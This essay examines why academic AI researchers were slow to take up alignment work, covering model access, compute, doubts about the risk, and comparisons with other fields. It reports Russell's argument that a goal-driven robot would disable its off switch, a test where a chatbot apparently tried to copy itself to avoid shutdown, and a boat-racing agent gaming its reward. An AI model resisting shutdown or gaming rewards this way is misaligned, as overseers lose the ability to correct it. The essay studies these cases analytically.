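A university group can now prove theorems about alignment, train small models under controlled conditions, examine the internals of any open model that fits on its machines, and test the behavior of most commercial models. It could show, for example, that a particular training method makes an open model more likely to deceive its users.

Academics usually cannot check whether a leading commercial model learned to deceive, and more compute would not give them the access they need. Transformer notes that the top language models are closed to everyone except their developers. Stanford HAI reports that developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an interface and released 80 without their training code. Strauss and colleagues list other material that only the companies have: logs of how people use the models, reports of safety incidents,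 the data used for fine-tuning, and the results of internal tests.

Governments have mostly tried to provide hardware. In the United States, the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million in September 2026 for a centre to run a permanent version. At $30,000 per GPU, the whole award would buy fewer than 1,200. Such a pool can help a group that has four GPUs and needs forty, but it can't train a frontier model. The help may also go mainly to universities that are already well equipped. Between 2014 and 2023, about 71% of the users of national computing resources were researchers at the most research-intensive universities.

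Britain's AI Research Resource began with £250 million and two supercomputers, at Cambridge and Bristol. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the government intends to expand it to twenty times its 2025 size by 2030. Demand is also growing, and *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes academics turning to private companies for computing power.

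The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models gives some outsiders more access to those models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that companies that sign the code must let external evaluators monitor models already on the market. These evaluators get the versions with the fewest safety restrictions, along with the written reasoning that the models produce before they answer. Ordinary customers see much less, and an academic team that qualifies as an evaluator could learn a lot from this access. But it is meant for assessing risks in finished models, so a professor who wants to study how a model acquires its goals during training would still need the developer to agree.

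## Doubts that the problem was near, real or tractable

Even a professor with tenure, a grant and enough GPUs could still turn down alignment research because it did not seem worth doing. Researchers who said so in the 2010s gave four reasons, often several in one conversation: dangerously capable AI was too far off, it would not behave as people feared, AI was already doing other harm that deserved the effort first, and nobody could do anything useful yet. Different evidence bears on each reason. For example, a sudden jump in AI capabilities weakens the claim that dangerous AI is far off, but does not show whether a capable system would resist being switched off.

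### Too far off

Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from February 2015, contains an early version of his much-repeated comparison with Mars. His argument runs:

1. Human-level AI will need significantly different algorithms and ideas from today's.
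2. It may therefore be hundreds or even thousands of years away.
3. Nobody can work productively now on a danger that distant, any more than on overpopulation on Mars.

Ng had evidence for the first premise. Translation programs had been trained on nearly all the text available in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn very differently. He may well be right, but language models later became fluent by training on even more text, so machines did not have to learn as efficiently as people do.

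He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. According to Fortune (2016), he did not object to other people starting a committee to study the danger, but said, "I don't want to be on it".

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor and a pioneer of deep learning, was also dismissive that year. He told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that some people were "grossly overestimating" progress. Machines learned slowly, from millions of examples, so he saw little chance of one rapidly improving itself until nobody could control it. Before he would say that a machine understood language, it would have to read a paragraph and answer any question about it roughly as a person would, and he thought that was still far off.

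One reply at the time was to make an argument that did not depend on the date. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published five months after Bengio's interview, described accidents that could happen with quite ordinary systems. Another reply was that most researchers did not share Ng's view of the date.

### What researchers expected

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate was a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and 90% by 2075.

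In a 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues set a harder test by asking when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They wrote to 1,634 people with papers at the 2015 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. Of those, 82% worked in academia. The invitation did not mention the subject, and respondents differed little from non-respondents in seniority, citations, gender or country of origin, so enthusiasts probably did not dominate the sample.

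*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar survey from late 2019 about machines that could do all or almost all the tasks people do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeats the 2016 question with a much larger group and compares the results with those of a 2022 round.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Year by which they gave a 50% chance |
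|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | 2061 |
| 2019 | AI and machine learning researchers | 2060 |
| 2022 | roughly 700 authors from the same two conferences | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals, of whom 1,714 answered this question | 2047 |

The typical forecast hardly changed for six years, then became thirteen years earlier within a single year. The 2023 survey took place in the autumn after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. It also covered more conferences and journals, but that does not seem to have caused the change.

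These dates depended heavily on how the question was worded, so respondents evidently did not have settled views. In 2023, half the respondents gave years for set probabilities, and their combined answers put the 50% date 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for set years, and their combined answers put it 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved from 2047 to 2116, though the two questions mean nearly the same thing.

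Still, few people in 2016 can have been as confident as Ng. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at everything by 2025, although it averaged all the respondents' curves, so a minority who expected AI soon could account for much of that 10%. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected such machines in 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America expected them in 74, or about 2090. North American departments presumably had many people who expected them that late, which is a fair reason to leave the problem to the next generation.

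The same survey suggests that most researchers thought there was something to worry about. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run result would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Asked about research on reducing the risks of AI, 48% wanted society to give it higher priority and 12% wanted lower. Some of them may have taken "risks" to mean unemployment or bias. But three years later, only 0.3% of the papers at the main conferences were about safety of any kind. Researchers can believe that somebody should work on a problem without intending to do it themselves, as Ng's remark about committees shows.

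By 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

### It would not behave as feared

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador rejected the danger itself. In September 2019 they argued, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, that people wrongly connect intelligence with a desire to dominate because the two went together in our own evolution. Orangutans are intelligent and live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun added a third premise in the online discussion that followed, which makes the argument:

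1. Animals that seek dominance do so because natural selection gave them the drive.
2. AI systems did not evolve, so they have only the goals that people give them.
3. People will not be foolish enough to give a powerful system a dangerous goal without safeguards.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces that discussion. Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on and gain power, because it can't achieve the goal otherwise. Stuart Russell defended the claim with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person.

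Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the robot has a probability *p* of being switched off before it gets the coffee. The robot can expect 1 − *p* points if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore better for any *p* above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. LeCun objected that any competent designer would add a penalty to the objective. Both objections amount to subtracting a penalty *c* for pressing the button, so that the robot presses it only if *c* is less than *p*. A large enough penalty removes the problem, as they said, but it has to cover every way of staying switched on, including ways the designer never thought of. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell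 answered that he wanted to prevent that too.

LeCun compared an AI system without safeguards to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would build one. Russell answered that companies were already giving powerful systems the wrong objective. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell took this as proof that the company had chosen badly the first time. LeCun could fairly reply that Facebook had noticed the mistake and corrected it. Their main disagreement was over whether people could do the same with a much more capable system. Bengio, who was moderating, suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem and Russell was not.

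By the end of the exchange, LeCun had agreed that designing good objectives is hard, and Zador had agreed that nobody had solved alignment. Their confidence that engineers would get it right depended on engineers doing the research, just as cars have brakes because somebody worked on them. So even if LeCun was right about the danger, his argument was a poor reason for the whole field to neglect alignment.

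People still argue about this. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines a test in which a chatbot appeared to try to save itself. The researchers had told it to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered, which is the kind of instruction LeCun thought nobody would write. They then showed it a company email saying that it was about to be shut down, with an explanation of how it might copy itself to another server. Geoffrey Hinton, another deep learning pioneer, had concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". When the magazine challenged him, he responded with the argument about subgoals. The test supports Russell's point that a system with a single overriding goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, but it shows little about how often this would happen without such instructions.

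### Other harms first

Ng worried more about jobs than about killer robots, and in 2016 Bengio worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and unemployment. Researchers in AI ethics went further, arguing that concern about hypothetical catastrophes takes limited attention and money from identifiable people whom AI systems already harm. Silva and Oduro have recently made this argument.

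Their evidence includes an interview in which Hinton called the replacement of people by machines "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". They reply that which threat is more serious depends on who decides what counts as a catastrophe. In their collection of conference papers, 78% of ethics papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety papers. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities in its abstract. Several papers had found that filters for toxic language and training meant to make models behave well could harm speakers of African American English, but they presented this as an ethics problem. This criticism has force even for someone who considers extinction the most important risk, because a safety researcher might reasonably want to know about a fault in a safety method.

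The claim that one subject crowds out the other is harder to support. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio wrote in 2024 that people had asked him to stop discussing catastrophic risks for this reason. He answered that nobody tells campaigners to keep quiet about climate change in case it distracts from child labour. The comparison is not exact, because conferences have limited places and funders have limited budgets. But the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, even as safety papers overtook them. Ethics lost some of its share at the machine learning and language conferences. Paper counts also don't measure political attention, which is mostly what Silva and Oduro mean.

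Concern for present harms may explain why some ethics researchers avoided alignment, but it can't explain the choices of the great majority of researchers, who studied neither ethics nor safety. In 2020, the two fields together made up only about 5% of the papers in the collection.

### Nothing useful to do yet

A researcher could accept that the danger was real and important and still see no way to start. Bengio later described this reasoning in Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay of August 2023:

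1. Human-level AI is decades to centuries away.
2. It will therefore probably work quite differently from current systems.
3. It is hard to design safety mechanisms for a system whose workings nobody knows.

LeCun took the same view in 2019, writing that until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for such a machine, "we are arguing about the sex of angels".

Tractability is how much progress we can expect from extra effort on a problem. In 2012 a student of image recognition had a task (naming the object in a photograph), a metric (the share of photographs in which the object was named wrongly) and systems that plainly failed at the task. If a new method cut the error rate from 20% to 18%, the student knew within days that it was an improvement.

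A student working on alignment in 2015 might have asked whether a system far more capable than any in existence would let people correct it, but there was no such system to test. The student could prove a theorem about idealised agents, but could not check whether future systems would fit its assumptions. After three years of work, neither the student nor the supervisor could have said with much confidence whether the problem was any closer to a solution.

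Simple programs did sometimes fail in the way alignment researchers worried about. In 2016, an OpenAI agent playing a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. But a designer who saw this could change the reward and try again. To most people it looked like a bug, and it took some imagination to see it as an early case of a serious problem.

The people who replied at the time thought they could narrow the question. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* narrowed it to five problems, and Russell proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Bengio liked Russell's approach and said in the 2019 discussion that it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues", although he continued with his own work.

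Alignment researchers disagreed about whether better-defined problems would help. *The role of academia in AI Safety* argued that a lack of concrete problems was keeping out excellent researchers who already believed the subject mattered. One commenter suggested that the alignment community should create "the ImageNet Challenge of AI Alignment", after the image recognition benchmark, and leave academics to solve it. Another agreed that this would be wonderful but said "you can't just wish that into existence", since the field was still looking for the right way to describe its problem. A third worried that watered-down problems would make alignment seem easier than it was.

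One of these commenters said that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network, had been well defined for at least two years, yet companies had made most of the progress. The post's author replied that academics had invented SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for explaining which inputs led to a model's output. Good definitions probably made it easier for academics to join, but did not guarantee that they would.

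### What language models supplied

From 2020, researchers could learn from the failures of GPT-3. It could do many things, but getting it to do them took skill, and it might answer a request with fluent but irrelevant text. Designers could not fix this by correcting a line of code, the way they could with the boat's reward.

The tasks and metrics both followed from how people wanted to use such models. They wanted a model to carry out instructions, refuse dangerous ones and not make things up. A research group could show people pairs of answers from the old and new versions of a model and count how often they preferred the new one. Or it could write 200 requests for dangerous information and count how many the model answered. If the number fell from 60 to 20, and the model was still as helpful with harmless requests, the group had a result that any reviewer could understand.

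The later literature leans heavily towards work of this kind. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers used automated metrics. Papers on scheming and control were as scarce in their collection as at the three main conferences. Even counting tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risks, there were only 28 such papers, or 1.3% of the collection. That figure understates the interest in catastrophic risks, because each paper counts under only one main topic and some interpretability research is meant to help detect deception. But if fear of catastrophe had drawn most of these researchers in, we would expect more than 28 papers directly about it.

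Krueger was surprised that so few AI researchers took up alignment out of curiosity, since it offered the kind of deep, unsolved problem that scientists usually love. He thinks they eventually took it up because alignment methods made language models useful and therefore valuable, and that worry about extinction had little to do with it at first. He noticed that worry spreading among established researchers only from 2021 and 2022, after the interest in methods had begun.

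The effect of commercial value is hard to separate from that of tractability, because the same models made alignment measurable and profitable at the same time. Commercial value best explains the research on training and attacks, since companies need chatbots that follow instructions and are hard to misuse. Interpretability, the largest topic, has had less obvious use in products. Many academics probably took it up because they finally had capable models to look inside, a motive closer to the curiosity Krueger had found missing.

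### A reasonable judgment or a rationalisation

In 2015, it was reasonable to expect human-level AI to take a long time. Researchers in the field had made large promises before and broken them. Systems could label photographs but could not discuss a paragraph, and even the people who built them did not foresee how far the same general methods would go. Bengio says that ChatGPT's command of language was "completely unexpected, for me and many others". He first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. After GPT-4, he revised his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

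It was less reasonable to conclude that almost nobody needed to prepare. Bengio recalls a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard over a nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi gave about a 10% chance. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Fermi's caution is appropriate for a scientist deciding what to believe, but deciding what to do calls for Szilard's. Machine learning researchers in 2016 also gave about a 10% chance to human-level AI arriving within nine years, and most of them played the possibility down, as Fermi had.

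Bengio also suspects that his reasons were not purely intellectual. He read a draft of Russell's 2019 book and understood the argument, but went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He writes that people want to believe their careers do good and will find comfort in reassuring arguments. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says he did not take the arguments seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild. So his change of mind had at least two causes, new evidence and a new emotional interest in it, and he may not be able to tell how much each contributed.

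Researchers may also have dismissed the problem out of habit. Krueger argued in *Facing AI extinction* (2023) that the main reasons for the dismissal were cultural and historical. In Krueger's account, after several cycles of hype, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had turned to narrower tasks. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers assumed that the outsiders were ignorant, though many researchers did not know the arguments themselves. The interviews in which most AI researchers had not heard of AI alignment fit this explanation, since people cannot have judged or rationalised away arguments they have never met.

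Several kinds of evidence could help tell judgment from rationalisation:

- **Personal stakes.** If doubt protected careers, it should vary with what people had to lose. In the 2016 survey, neither seniority nor citations predicted when researchers expected human-level AI. This counts slightly against rationalisation, but everyone in the sample had a stake in machine learning, and the date is only one of the four doubts. Asking equally well-informed people outside the field would be a better test.
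- **Tests set in advance.** A doubter who says what would change their mind, and then changes it, is probably responding to evidence. Bengio's test of reading a paragraph and answering questions is a good example, since he did change his mind once machines could more or less do it. Most doubters named no such test.
- **Consistent standards.** A researcher who thought human-level AI too remote to make safe should also have thought it too remote to promise benefits from. Comparing what the same people wrote in grant proposals and in newspapers would show whether they did.
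- **What happened when the incentives changed.** If doubt about the danger was what kept people out, they should have dropped it before joining.

Krueger recalls that as alignment became an accepted technical problem, the usual attitude in the field was that it was obviously a problem but not an existential risk. If he is right, many researchers took up the work while still doubting the risk of extinction, so that doubt can't have been enough on its own to keep them out. The lack of anything useful to do was probably the bigger obstacle.

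## Testing the explanations on other fields and on the rise after 2022

Other new subjects that machine learning researchers could have taken up in the 2010s faced the same conferences, funders and tenure committees as alignment. If those institutions were enough to delay a new subject, they should have delayed the others too. If one of the others spread quickly, that would show that the institutions hold a subject back only in combination with something else, such as a lack of clear results.

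Three subjects make useful comparisons with alignment. The first is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. The second is algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat some groups of people worse than others. The third is neural networks, which were out of favour in academic machine learning for years before they became dominant. The rise in safety papers after 2022 allows a different kind of test, in which alignment research is compared at two dates.

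The table shows what to expect in each case if a single explanation were the main cause of delay:

| Main cause of delay | Adversarial examples | Fairness | Neural networks before 2012 | Alignment, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers resist new subjects | Slow | Slow | Slow if reviewers saw them as a departure | No rise |
| No earmarked grants | Slow | Slow | Slow | No rise until new programmes produce papers |
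| Incentives favour quick, measurable results | Fast | Fast once researchers can measure the harm | Fast wherever they win on a benchmark | Rise once failures are easy to count |
| Career risk from a disreputable topic | Fast | Unclear | Slow | Rise only if the stigma fades |
| Lack of compute or models | Fast | Fast | Slow until hardware improves | Rise once capable models are available |
| Doubt that the problem is real or tractable | Fast after a clear demonstration | Fast after documented harm | Slow until a decisive result | Rise after chatbots fail in public |
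| **What happened** | Fast from about 2016 | Own conference within four years | Slow, then very fast | Roughly fourfold rise |

If reviewers' resistance and a lack of grants were enough to slow uptake, researchers should have been slow to take up both adversarial examples and fairness. Fast uptake of either would show that these causes are not enough on their own. The other explanations are harder to refute because they allow for fast uptake under the right conditions.

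### Adversarial examples

In December 2013 Christian Szegedy of Google and six co-authors posted a preprint showing that a change too small for people to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. A year later, some of the same researchers published a recipe for such changes that takes one step:

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient)

The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the classifier's error. The recipe moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the error. Suppose the classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. For an image with 150,000 values, weights of average size 0.01 and an ε of 0.01 (1% of the brightness range), the score changes by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15. Changes too small to notice in any one pixel can together easily reverse the classifier's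 answer.

A student with one GPU could run this on thousands of images in an afternoon. The measure of success was also simple, the share of images that a model still classified correctly when an attacker could change each pixel by at most ε.

Research on adversarial examples took two or three years to spread. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts papers on attacks and defences that later review articles cited. It finds few of either until about 2015, then rapid growth led by papers on attacks. By November 2019, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2018) could point readers to a list of more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. The list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Researchers there have continued it with an automatic classifier, which found another 2,806 papers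 in just under a year.

These preprints measure interest rather than acceptance, but conferences were receptive too. ICLR accepted at least nine papers on defences for its 2018 meeting. Carlini and two colleagues soon got around six of the defences completely and a seventh partly. Reviewers had accepted a lot of weak work on a four-year-old subject, which is hard to reconcile with a general hostility to new subjects.

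Security researchers had studied attacks on learned classifiers, such as spam filters, for about a decade before the term "adversarial examples" came into use. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) criticizes recent papers on neural networks because they seem unaware of that earlier research. Most machine learning researchers took an interest only when the problem appeared in the models they were using. Their interest grew without any change in how conferences or universities worked, and this resembles what happened to alignment after ChatGPT.

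Adversarial robustness was also the largest topic among safety papers at the three main conferences from 2020 to 2022, until interpretability overtook it in 2023. The first part of AI safety to become established at these conferences was one where experiments needed few resources and researchers agreed on how to score the results.

### Algorithmic fairness

A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning first met alongside NeurIPS in 2014. By 2018 the subject had its own conference, now called FAccT. Silva and Oduro report that it accepted 70 papers in 2020 and 206 in 2025. About two thirds of all AI ethics papers in those years appeared at general machine learning and language conferences, so fairness researchers kept publishing outside FAccT.

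Silva and Oduro trace AI ethics to studies that documented discrimination by systems already in use in face analysis, health care and web search. In another early case, in 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program American courts used to predict whether defendants would commit another crime. Among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

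Both could be right. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *t* the share of reoffenders whom the program flags. Then the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags is

p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

If *v* and *t* are both 60%, the false alarm rate is 1 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 40% for a group in which half the people reoffend, and 0.33 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 13% for a group in which a quarter do. A program can therefore be equally reliable for both groups and still wrongly flag far more people in one of them. Several researchers proved versions of this conflict in 2016. ProPublica had published its data, so anyone with a laptop could test a proposed remedy on real cases.

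In 2019, the National Science Foundation and Amazon announced a joint programme on fairness in AI, worth up to $20 million, and the US military's research agency began one on defending models against deception. This earmarked money came after both subjects were well established at conferences. Bao and colleagues argue that funders tend to recognise a new subject later than conferences and journals do, because their review panels and grant cycles work on longer timescales. The lack of alignment programmes before 2023 was therefore less unusual than it looks.

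Fairness is harder to compare with alignment than adversarial examples are. Many fairness researchers came from law and the social sciences, which have their own journals and funders, and anti-discrimination law had already established that the harm mattered. Alignment researchers in 2016 could not point to comparable victims. A young academic could also specialise in fairness with less risk to their career, because many departments count FAccT papers towards tenure but not posts on the Alignment Forum, which alignment researchers set up for their own work.

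### Neural networks before 2012

The history of neural networks is the best evidence that academic institutions can delay a good idea. Neural networks were popular in the early 1990s, then lost ground to support vector machines, another method for classifying data. In 2003, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that neural networks had been out of favour for five years. They reported that, according to the organisers of NeurIPS in 2000, papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, and papers about support vector machines were more likely to be.

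This is better evidence than most, because Simard and colleagues wrote it at the time, long before anyone knew that neural networks would become the dominant method. But they give no figures, and a correlation can't show whether reviewers were unfair or the papers were weaker. Some neural network papers were certainly still accepted. ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 2000* lists 152 papers from that year's conference, including *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, by Yoshua Bengio and two co-authors, which describes a forerunner of the models behind today's chatbots.

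*La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) reports that from 1995 to 2007 conferences rejected papers on neural networks and institutional support was scarce. Part of the evidence is anonymous interviews with three French computer scientists. One recalled that until 2010 nobody who used a neural network could get a paper accepted, but Bengio's paper shows that this is an exaggeration. *Deep Nets* (2018) contains a milder recollection, that it was "sometimes hard to publish neural network papers".

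Cardon and colleagues also report that NeurIPS turned down the advocates of neural networks in 2007, so they held their own session and took participants by bus to a Vancouver hotel. Yann LeCun gave a talk there on who was afraid of non-convex functions, a reference to the critics' main objection. Training a support vector machine reliably finds the single best solution, whereas training a neural network can get stuck at a poor one. This was a real weakness, and one interviewee said only about five laboratories in the world could make the networks work. Reviewers who rejected neural network papers may have been applying a sensible standard that happened to favour the wrong method.

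Their main funder was the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) describes how one of the institute's programmes brought together the groups led by Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Bengio in Montreal and LeCun in New York. Support from this one sympathetic funder helped keep the subject going while most of the field worked on something else.

Good benchmark results did not change many minds about neural networks at first. In 2003 Simard and colleagues reported an error rate of 0.4% on a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, compared with 0.6% for the best support vector machine they listed. They noted that people still thought training a neural network required "arcane black magic". This counts against the idea that academics will take up any subject with cheap experiments and a clear score.

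The 2012 result was much larger. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that nobody entered a deep learning model in the ImageNet image recognition contest in 2010 or 2011, when the best error rate was 25.8%. AlexNet, the only deep learning entry in 2012, had an error rate of 16.4%, about ten points lower than the runner-up's. By 2014 nearly all the entries used deep learning. The change had started somewhat earlier in speech recognition. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) reports that researchers in that field recognised deep learning's promise between 2009 and early 2012.

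Bao and colleagues show that the established conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, followed ICLR, the new deep learning conference. They compared keywords from the abstracts at all three and found that the conferences became steadily more alike between 2013 and 2022.

Peer review may well have slowed work on neural networks, but so did weak hardware and small datasets. Cardon and colleagues report that in 2009 researchers used graphics chips to train networks up to 70 times faster. Because of academic resistance, advocates seem to have needed an overwhelming result when a good one might otherwise have been enough. Once they had it, the same conferences and universities took up neural networks within a few years.

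### The rise after 2022

Safety's share of accepted papers at the three main conferences rose from 1.0% in 2022 to 4.2% in 2024, while the formal rules of academic life hardly changed. Asterisk's *Saving Academics from Themselves* points out that doctorates and tenure still follow the same timetable as before the AI boom. Conferences still relied on unpaid reviewers, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that reviewing is hard to reform because nobody has a more reliable way to judge so many papers so quickly. ICML did add a small track for position papers in 2024.

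Something that stays the same can't explain a change by itself. It can still explain why the change came late, as a simple model shows. Suppose researchers choose alignment when its appeal to them is greater than the cost that institutions attach to it. The cost is *c* for everyone. The appeal varies from person to person along a bell curve with an average of *e* and a standard deviation of 1. The share who choose alignment is then

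1 − Φ(c − e)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A share of 1.0% means that c − e is 2.33, and a share of 4.2% means that it is 1.73. If the cost stayed the same from 2022 to 2024, the average appeal must have risen by 0.6. But if the cost had been 0.6 lower all along, the share would already have been 4.2% in 2022, with no help from ChatGPT.

The paper counts depend only on the difference between *c* and *e*, so they can't show whether the early share was low because institutions discouraged alignment work or because few people found it appealing. They do show that something other than fixed rules changed. The obvious candidates are capable chatbots with visible faults and easier access to models through open weights. The new public grant programmes came too late to produce many of the 2024 papers.

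Career risk depends partly on rules and partly on colleagues' opinions. Tenure procedures stayed the same, but colleagues can stop looking down on a subject within months, and ChatGPT probably made alignment more respectable as well as easier to study. However, the stigma had already been fading. Krueger remembers that open mockery had given way to politeness by about 2016, but safety papers remained rare for six more years.

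Authors submitted the 2024 papers about 10 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Students who applied for a doctorate because of ChatGPT could have started in autumn 2023 at the earliest, so most of the authors must already have been working in machine learning or a related field. They switched to alignment under the same tenure and reviewing rules that had supposedly kept them away from it.

Institutions may have had more influence on which kinds of alignment research academics chose. In a 2023 forum post, *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam predicted that public interest would bring in academics faster than any other group. One lecturer there was planning a course that would include scalable oversight, and four more were reading about existential risk. A commenter replied that serious AI conferences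 mostly want papers that show something works or explain a known phenomenon with theory. The commenter therefore expected academics to study how to stop chatbots from telling people how to make bombs, and could not imagine how anyone would publish enough for a dissertation on aligning a fully autonomous agent with everyone's interests.

This was a good forecast. From 2019 to 2026, the three conferences accepted 286 papers on attacking models to find their weaknesses and 27 on the theory of idealised agents. This difference suggests that conferences still favoured some kinds of alignment work over others after the subject became popular. It would also arise if theoretical work were harder to do well, or if theorists preferred to publish elsewhere.

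### Why a few companies and nonprofits moved first

An academic who wants to start something new usually needs several people to agree. Suppose that 5% of experts take alignment seriously, and a grant proposal succeeds if at least two of its three randomly chosen reviewers do. Its chance is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Someone who needs only one donor, and can approach 20 who are on average as sceptical as the reviewers, has about a 64% chance of finding one if each has a 5% chance of being convinced (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real reviewers and donors are not chosen at random, but the calculation illustrates how a small minority can start an organisation long before it could win a vote.

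The early organisations fit this account. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI's predecessor and soon made the dangers of advanced AI its main concern. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his number one risk for the century in a 2011 interview. Elon Musk and Sam Altman had both publicly called advanced AI a threat to humanity before they helped found OpenAI in 2015. All of them could hire people to work on the problem without first persuading a committee of sceptical colleagues.

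The same thing happened inside universities when a convinced academic found a donor who shared their view. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with a donor's money, and Russell's centre at Berkeley followed in 2016. Having such a donor seems to have mattered more than being outside a university.

Facebook and Baidu had plenty of money and GPUs and no tenure committees, but neither became an early centre of alignment research, so freedom from academic rules was not enough. Cardon and colleagues name both, along with Google, among the companies whose data and computing power helped neural networks succeed. This shows that both could take up a new subject quickly. LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, thought the danger was not real, and Ng, who led Baidu's research, thought it was too remote to work on.

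Two sceptical research leaders are too few to test the explanation well. Google fits it less well, because researchers at Google Brain helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* even though Google was not founded out of any such concern. A few interested employees and a tolerant manager were apparently enough to produce one paper. Commercial value doesn't explain the early start either, since OpenAI and DeepMind had no chatbot to improve with human ratings in 2017. It probably does explain why most large AI companies have done some alignment work since.

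The comparison with nonprofits is even more skewed, because it includes organisations founded to study alignment, which can't be late to it, and leaves out the many research charities that never took it up. Nonprofits as a group were probably no quicker than universities.

### How far the comparisons can be trusted

The comparison covers only three subjects, all of which eventually succeeded. A subject that died out in 2005 because reviewers or funders rejected it would have no conference and no list of 13,697 papers, so the comparison may make academic institutions look more open than they are. Alignment also differs from each case in several ways. For example, adversarial examples had cheaper experiments, a clearer score and less stigma, and one case can't show which of these mattered most.

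The rise after 2022 has the same problem. Within about a year, chatbots became famous, companies released capable open models, prominent researchers warned publicly of extinction, and employers began competing for people with safety experience. Each of these would likely have increased the number of safety papers.

The changing meaning of "alignment" also complicates the account. Roytburg and Miller use the word for research on both safety and ethics. Under that definition, many fairness papers would count as alignment papers, and academic work on alignment would have started years earlier. They also mention critics who use the word "safetywashing" for treating benchmark scores and tests of attacks as substitutes for what people value. Some researchers may have added fashionable words to work they would have done anyway.

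Silva and Oduro reduced this problem by having a language model judge each abstract as a whole, partly because "alignment" in a machine learning paper can also mean lining up two images. They found that papers became more committed to safety as the subject grew, whereas relabelling should have produced more papers that mentioned it only in passing. Their two models often disagreed about how committed a paper was, so this is only modest evidence against relabelling. But relabelling would have to be very common to account for the rise. If a third of the 370 safety papers from 2024 were old work under a new name, the remaining 247 would still be 2.8% of accepted papers, nearly three times the share in 2022.
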